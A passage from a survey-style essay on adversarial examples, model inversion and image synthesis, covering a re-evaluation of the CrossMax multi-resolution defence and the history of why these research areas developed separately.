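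AutoAttack did not reveal the problem on its own. Torp and colleagues note that it combines four attacks with fixed settings, which makes results comparable between models. But it does not adapt to an unusual component such as CrossMax. CrossMax uses the third-highest score for each class, which comes from one layer at a time, and that layer can change at every step of the attack. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had described this "cat-and-mouse" effect as an advantage of their design.

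Zhang and colleagues replaced CrossMax with a plain average, attacked that version, and tried the resulting images on the original defence. They also averaged each gradient over repeated random alterations. The table gives the accuracy that remained as they strengthened the attack, measured on 100 images and averaged over ten runs:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
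| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Projected gradient descent, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Attack on the version without CrossMax, then transfer | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradients also averaged over random alterations | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps and averaging, and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Combined with a second adapted attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

These results correct the first version of the evaluation, *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, which reported robust accuracy near zero but had an error in its code. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, showed that each round of the attack measured its 8/255 limit from the previous round's output instead of the original image, so the total change could reach 160/255 over 20 rounds. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the mistake and checked the new version's final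 images with a separate program.

Fort's own attack, which stayed within the limit, left a preliminary robust accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100. He tested a stronger model than the first evaluation did, using predictions from all 54 layers. His figure doesn't contradict the 13.6%, because the models and attacks differ. A better attack could lower either number, and both are already far below the original claim of about 48%.

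Fort also questioned whether every successful attack should count as a failure of the network. He showed a lecture audience two attacked images and a short list of possible classes. The audience mostly agreed with the network that a house was now a road and a sea was now a mountain. If people see a different class, the image does not meet the definition of a Type II adversarial example, even though it is within the distance limit. However, we can't tell how often this happens from two images and a restricted choice of answers. Zhang and colleagues found that some of their perturbations were clearly interpretable and others did not seem to be.

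The corrected results are evidence against the Interpretability-Robustness Hypothesis in its general form. Searches with no distance limit produced recognisable pictures from this network, but small perturbations could still mislead it most of the time. Zhang and colleagues point to an earlier defence, ME-Net, which also had interpretable perturbations and low robustness. Ganz and colleagues, however, obtained robustness by training for aligned gradients, so how a network acquires such gradients seems to matter.

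This also limits the idea that one image prior can serve both defence and synthesis. In synthesis, the prior only has to lead the search to one good picture, and the person running the search wants it to work. A defence is harder because there must be no misleading image within the limit, and the attacker is free to search without the prior. Removing CrossMax was a choice of this kind. Zhang and colleagues accept that the multi-resolution prior is useful for visualisation and image generation, and their attack gives no reason to doubt this. But good pictures from Direct Ascent Synthesis are not evidence that the defence works.

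### Shared mathematics and borrowed engineering

Boundary repulsion follows most directly from the common objective. Decision-based attacks and label-only inversion attacks both use labels to estimate how the network's scores change with the input, and differ mainly in where they start and which way they move. Trapdoors also depend on the shared search, because any attempt to raise the score for a class can end at an easy false solution. Their limited success against inversion is also consistent with the common objective, since a search with a different loss or step size can avoid the false solution.

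Generator-restricted adversarial examples and generator-based inversion use the same allowed set C. A defence that cleans inputs with a generator also uses C, replacing each input with the nearest image in the set before classification. This replacement needs only an image prior and would work the same way for removing scratches from a photograph. The classifier affects the defence only through how it classifies the cleaned image.

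*Boosting Model Inversion Attacks with Adversarial Examples* mostly borrows adversarial examples as an engineering tool, using them as extra training data for a separate network. They helped only in combination with a semantic loss, which the common objective did not predict. Only part of the multi-scale method carries over. Building an image from several resolutions changes the path of any gradient search, so it can help with both synthesis and transferable attacks. CrossMax has no role in synthesis, and most of the robustness that AutoAttack measured disappeared when Zhang and colleagues attacked the network without CrossMax.

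## Why the three areas developed separately

In 2025, Fort and Whitaker described model inversion, adversarial examples and image synthesis as problems that "have traditionally been studied separately". Ho and colleagues made a narrower claim in the same year, that model inversion and Type I adversarial attacks had been "two previously distinct research areas". Both papers mention the separation in passing and don't measure it, for example by counting citations between the areas. The history supports the claim fairly well for model inversion, a topic in privacy research, but much less for adversarial examples and image synthesis, whose researchers had been in close contact since about 2014.

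### Where each line of research began

Input optimisation is older than any of the three areas in its present form. In 1989, Linden and Kindermann published a method for inverting a multilayer network. They kept the weights fixed and adjusted the input step by step until the output came close to a chosen target.

Research on evasion grew out of everyday security problems, such as spammers trying to get messages past filters and criminals trying to make viruses look harmless. In *Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Training*, a 2016 guest lecture at Berkeley, Goodfellow began his timeline with an attack on a spam filter that Dalvi and colleagues published in 2004. *A Brief Introduction to Adversarial Examples* mentions a 2011 study in which Google's Safe Browsing team reported on several years of attempts to evade its malware detection. Biggio and colleagues fooled neural networks in 2013.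 Later that year, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues released *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, which brought the problem to the attention of deep learning researchers.

People who visualised networks wanted to know what the networks had learned. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman published images generated to represent individual classes in 2013, and a year later Vedaldi and Mahendran rebuilt images from a network's internal representations. Neither project involved an attacker or a victim.

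Privacy attacks started in medicine. The 2014 attack on the warfarin model used neither images nor an input gradient. Model inversion came to resemble adversarial examples and image synthesis computationally only in 2015, when Fredrikson and colleagues used gradient descent to reconstruct faces. They presented that work at a computer security conference.

Researchers in generative modelling instead trained networks to produce images. The variational autoencoder, which learns to compress images into short codes and generate images from such codes, dates from 2013, and the first GAN from 2014. Researchers in the other areas began using generative models later, mainly as image priors.

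### How Szegedy found adversarial examples

According to Fort and Whitaker, researchers discovered adversarial attacks because they were trying to turn a network's internal representation back into an image. Fort and Whitaker cite no source for this, and their reference list does not include the 2013 paper by Szegedy and colleagues.

Szegedy's own account confirms only part of the story. In an interview published as Scale AI's *Christian Szegedy*, he said that he discovered adversarial examples in 2011 and set them aside for almost two years. He and his manager had planned a paper with a title like "Blind Spots in Neural Networks", but he never got round to it. Then Zaremba suggested combining the finding with other curious properties of networks. Some of the other contributors dropped out, so the paper ended up being mostly about adversarial examples. Szegedy does not explain in the interview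 what he was trying to do in 2011.

In *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), Goodfellow recalls coining the term "adversarial examples" while helping to write the paper. His earliest written record of Szegedy's work is an e-mail from 2012, which is consistent with a discovery well before publication.

The best evidence for the motive is second-hand. *What are adversarial examples?* (Chadha, 2020) contains notes on a lecture that Goodfellow gave at Stanford. According to the notes, Szegedy wanted to understand how an accurate image classifier worked, so he used gradient ascent to try to turn a picture of one object into a picture of another. The network changed its answer, but the picture looked the same to a person. A slide in Goodfellow's Berkeley lecture, headed "Turning Objects into 'Airplanes'", is consistent with this account. The notes date the events to 2013 rather than 2011, so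 they are not reliable on every detail.

If the notes are right about the motive, Szegedy was attempting something closer to image synthesis than to inverting a representation, since someone who uses a network to turn a picture of a dog into an airplane expects wings to appear. Fort and Whitaker would then be right that adversarial examples began as a failed attempt to produce a meaningful image, though they name the wrong kind of attempt. The published paper also fits an interest in understanding networks, because its other main finding concerned what individual units represent. Biggio and colleagues arrived at the same kind of attack from computer security, so adversarial examples have at least two origins, and only one of them involves synthesis.

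### Fooling images as a case in two areas

Fooling images come from *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, which Nguyen and colleagues released in December 2014. In terms of the shared formula, the search for a fooling image resembles synthesis because it has a target class and no photograph that the result must stay close to. The test of success comes from adversarial attacks, since the network must be confident that the image shows the target class when a person sees nothing of the kind. The same image would be a failure for someone trying to synthesise a recognisable picture.

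Readers connected adversarial examples and fooling images almost immediately. *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)* began as slides on Szegedy's paper for a reading group at Carnegie Mellon University in November 2014, and then added notes on the fooling images. Karpathy's *Breaking Linear Classifiers on ImageNet* called the two sets of results "very closely related". A blog post, *When DNNs go wrong* (2017), took fooling images as its first case of adversarial examples, and presented studying what breaks a network as another way to understand it.

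Goodfellow at first kept fooling images separate from adversarial examples. In *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, he put fooling images among "rubbish class" examples, meaning inputs that belong to none of the classes the network knows. By 2018, he preferred a broader definition, under which adversarial examples are inputs "that an attacker has intentionally designed to cause the model to make a mistake". This definition doesn't require a small change to an image, or even an original image. One of his examples is his own photograph of an apple in a mesh bag, which a leading vision model could tag only as "material". A fooling image meets this definition if its maker wanted the network to be wrong.

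The broader definition depends on the attacker's intention. In model inversion, an attacker who reconstructs a stranger's face instead of Alice's was trying to get a true likeness, not to make the network err, so the false positive is not an adversarial example by Goodfellow's definition. It can be one by Tang and colleagues' definition, which considers only the network's and the judge's answers. Goodfellow included unsuccessful attacks because every network's error rate on adversarial examples would otherwise be 100%. But a definition based on intention also puts images with the same mathematical description into different categories.

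### Different victims

Goodfellow's 2018 lecture describes machine learning as a pipeline in which training data produce parameters, which then turn new inputs into outputs. An attacker can corrupt the training data, extract sensitive information from the parameters, or copy the model by observing its outputs. An attacker can also supply adversarial examples as new inputs, which Goodfellow calls distinct from the other security concerns.

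The three areas also differ in whom they can harm. An adversarial example that makes the firm's camera admit the wrong person harms the firm, while model inversion that reconstructs Alice's face from the network harms Alice, even if she left the firm years ago and the camera has never made a mistake. Image synthesis need not harm anyone. NIST's taxonomy, which sorts attacks by the attacker's goal, likewise puts evasion and the reconstruction of private data under different headings, and it omits synthesis because synthesis is not an attack.

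This arrangement helps a firm decide what to protect, but it hides the fact that model inversion and adversarial attacks both involve changing an input. The difference in victims therefore explains why the two groups of researchers asked different questions, but not why they would ignore each other's search methods.

Taxonomies probably reflected the division more than they caused it. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (Akhtar, Mian and colleagues, 2021) defines model inversion in its glossary as an attack that reconstructs individual training samples. Most inversion attackers look for a representative face, which is an easier aim, so by 2021 specialists in one area were describing the other somewhat inaccurately. The survey's definition of adversarial attacks would have made it easier to connect the areas, because it includes any image that people would still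 label correctly, even a generated one, and treats the usual distance limit as a special case.

### Different measures of success

The way researchers measured success probably did more to keep the areas apart. Researchers studying adversarial examples usually report the fooling rate, which is the share of adversarial images that the target model misclassifies, or its complement, robust accuracy. Computing either requires the correct label for every altered image.

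In his 2018 lecture, Goodfellow explains how the distance limit provides that answer. Asking people to label each attack image is slow and expensive. If the change is small enough, the altered image can keep the label of the original photograph, and a computer can do all the scoring. He adds that researchers should set ε as high as they can without changing what the image shows, so that the test covers as many inputs as possible, and that the limit was never meant to make changes invisible.

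The labels that altered images inherit from the originals are reliable only if the measure of distance is suitable. On handwritten digits, Goodfellow found a 4 and a 9 that were only 2.83 apart in Euclidean distance. Random noise of up to 0.3 per pixel moved another 4 by 4.8, but it was still a 4. A Euclidean limit large enough to include that noise would therefore also include changes from one digit to another. The maximum norm ranked the two cases correctly, at 0.3 for the noise and 0.76 for the closest pair of different digits.

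This method cannot score fooling images or reconstructed faces, because they have no nearby photograph from which to inherit a label. Researchers who measured progress this way therefore had little reason to include them. Privacy researchers needed another automatic way to score results and adopted the evaluation model, while synthesis researchers used measures of image quality such as the Fréchet Inception Distance. A better result on one of these scores is weak evidence of a better result on the others, and it would not have counted as progress in a neighbouring area. Goodfellow called the game with a distance limit a tool for basic research that was irrelevant to most practical purposes.

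Image synthesis and model inversion shared some secondary measures. Ho and colleagues note that several inversion studies also report the Fréchet Inception Distance. Others use the Knowledge Extraction Score, which tests reconstructions by training a new classifier on them. Yin and colleagues tested DeepInversion's synthesised images in much the same way in 2019. But attack accuracy remained the main measure in inversion research.

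### Datasets, conferences and the number of papers

Researchers in the three areas chose datasets to suit their different aims. Robustness and synthesis researchers could both use ImageNet or CIFAR-10, because a category such as "dog" works well for testing both whether a network is wrong and whether a picture is recognisable. Neither dataset suits a privacy attack on a person, because such categories don't identify individuals. Most inversion researchers therefore used faces from CelebA or FaceScrub, which made their results harder to compare with those of the other two areas and may have reinforced the separation.

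Separate conferences can explain, at most, why the first few years of work on model inversion stayed apart from the other two areas. The machine learning conference ICLR (2024) gave its Test of Time award to the paper that introduced the variational autoencoder and named Szegedy's paper as the runner-up, so generative modelling and adversarial examples had the same audience from the beginning. Goodfellow gave his 2018 lecture as a keynote at a workshop of a major security conference, so people who worked on adversarial examples also met privacy researchers. Ho and colleagues' paper appeared at a computer vision conference.

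The volume of work may have mattered more. Akhtar and colleagues counted over 3,000 papers on adversarial attacks and defences since their previous survey, which covered work up to 2018. Few people could follow that literature and another one as well. For their new survey, they mainly considered peer-reviewed work from leading computer vision and machine learning sources to ensure authenticity, but this would leave out most papers from security conferences.

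### Links drawn before 2025

Some researchers worked in more than one of these areas, which is evidence against a strict separation. In 2014, Goodfellow was the first author of both the paper that introduced GANs and *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, written with Shlens and Szegedy. David Warde-Farley, who co-wrote the GAN paper, later wrote with Goodfellow about adversarial perturbations. Anh Nguyen was the first author of the work on fooling images and, two years later, of Plug and Play Generative Networks, which treats fooling images as synthesis without a prior.

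Goodfellow also came close to Fort and Whitaker's argument nine years earlier. Near the end of his 2016 lecture, he described a "universal engineering machine", in which one would train a network to predict how well a design performs and then search for the input with the highest prediction. In Chadha's notes, the example is a network that estimates a car's speed from its blueprint. In practice, a search for the fastest car is likely to find a blueprint whose speed the network overestimates. Goodfellow concluded that inputs unlike the training data were a bottleneck for this kind of optimisation in general. On this view, adversarial examples are why input optimisation fails as a design tool, and solving one problem would help with the other. Fort and Whitaker added a practical way to get better pictures out of an ordinary model.

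Fleuret also made the connection in *Optimizing inputs*, a handout for a university course on deep learning, which covers synthesis from a classifier and adversarial examples in a single unit. He says that a network trained only to classify has "strong generative capabilities", which is very close to Fort and Whitaker's main conclusion. The handout is undated, so it doesn't show who said this first, but its use in teaching suggests that the point was not obscure.

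Links to privacy research came later and were fewer. In 2019, four years after the first attacks on face classifiers, Zhang and colleagues described the noise from their pixel search as adversarial examples, and Mejia and colleagues tested whether a robust network is easier to invert. Privacy research was still somewhat separate in 2025, when Fort and Whitaker named model inversion as one of the three problems but cited no work on privacy attacks. By model inversion, they mostly mean recovering an image from its representation. The claim that the areas developed separately is weakest for this kind of inversion, because Vedaldi had worked on both it and class pictures by 2014.

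### Lessons that one area learned late

Because the areas developed separately, deep learning researchers may have had to relearn something security researchers already knew, that simple models are vulnerable too. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy complained in 2014 that people often took adversarial examples for a flaw of deep networks, although linear classifiers have the same problem. Security researchers had been attacking much simpler models since the early work on spam filters. But Szegedy's earlier paper had also reported that shallow softmax regression was vulnerable, so anyone who read it closely could have avoided the mistake without knowing any work on spam.

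Transfer between networks is a better example. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues reported that the same altered image often misleads a second network trained on different data. In 2016, Yanpei Liu and colleagues made adversarial images against four networks at once and tried them on a fifth. The fifth network classified between 0% and 6% of the images correctly, depending on which network they held back, according to the results Goodfellow reproduces in his 2018 lecture. Even when five networks agree about an image, a person may see something else.

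In 2019, Santurkar and colleagues warned that the classifier behind the Inception Score was probably overconfident about their synthesized pictures. In the same year, Zhang and colleagues introduced the practice of using an evaluation model to assess reconstructed faces. Almost all later studies of model inversion adopted this method, although researchers working on synthesis already had reason to distrust this kind of assessment. Ho and colleagues' analysis of how transfer distorts its results did not appear until 2025.

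The separation of the three areas is probably only part of the explanation. Zhang and colleagues knew about adversarial examples, and their safeguard seemed to work because it rejected every noise-like image. The misleading faces that both networks accept are harder to notice than noise because each looks like a real person.

Research on attacks adapted to a particular defence followed a similar pattern. In 2018, Goodfellow argued that adversarial examples remained an unsolved problem mainly because attackers can react to a defence. Smith and colleagues tested model inversion defences against adapted attacks in 2026.
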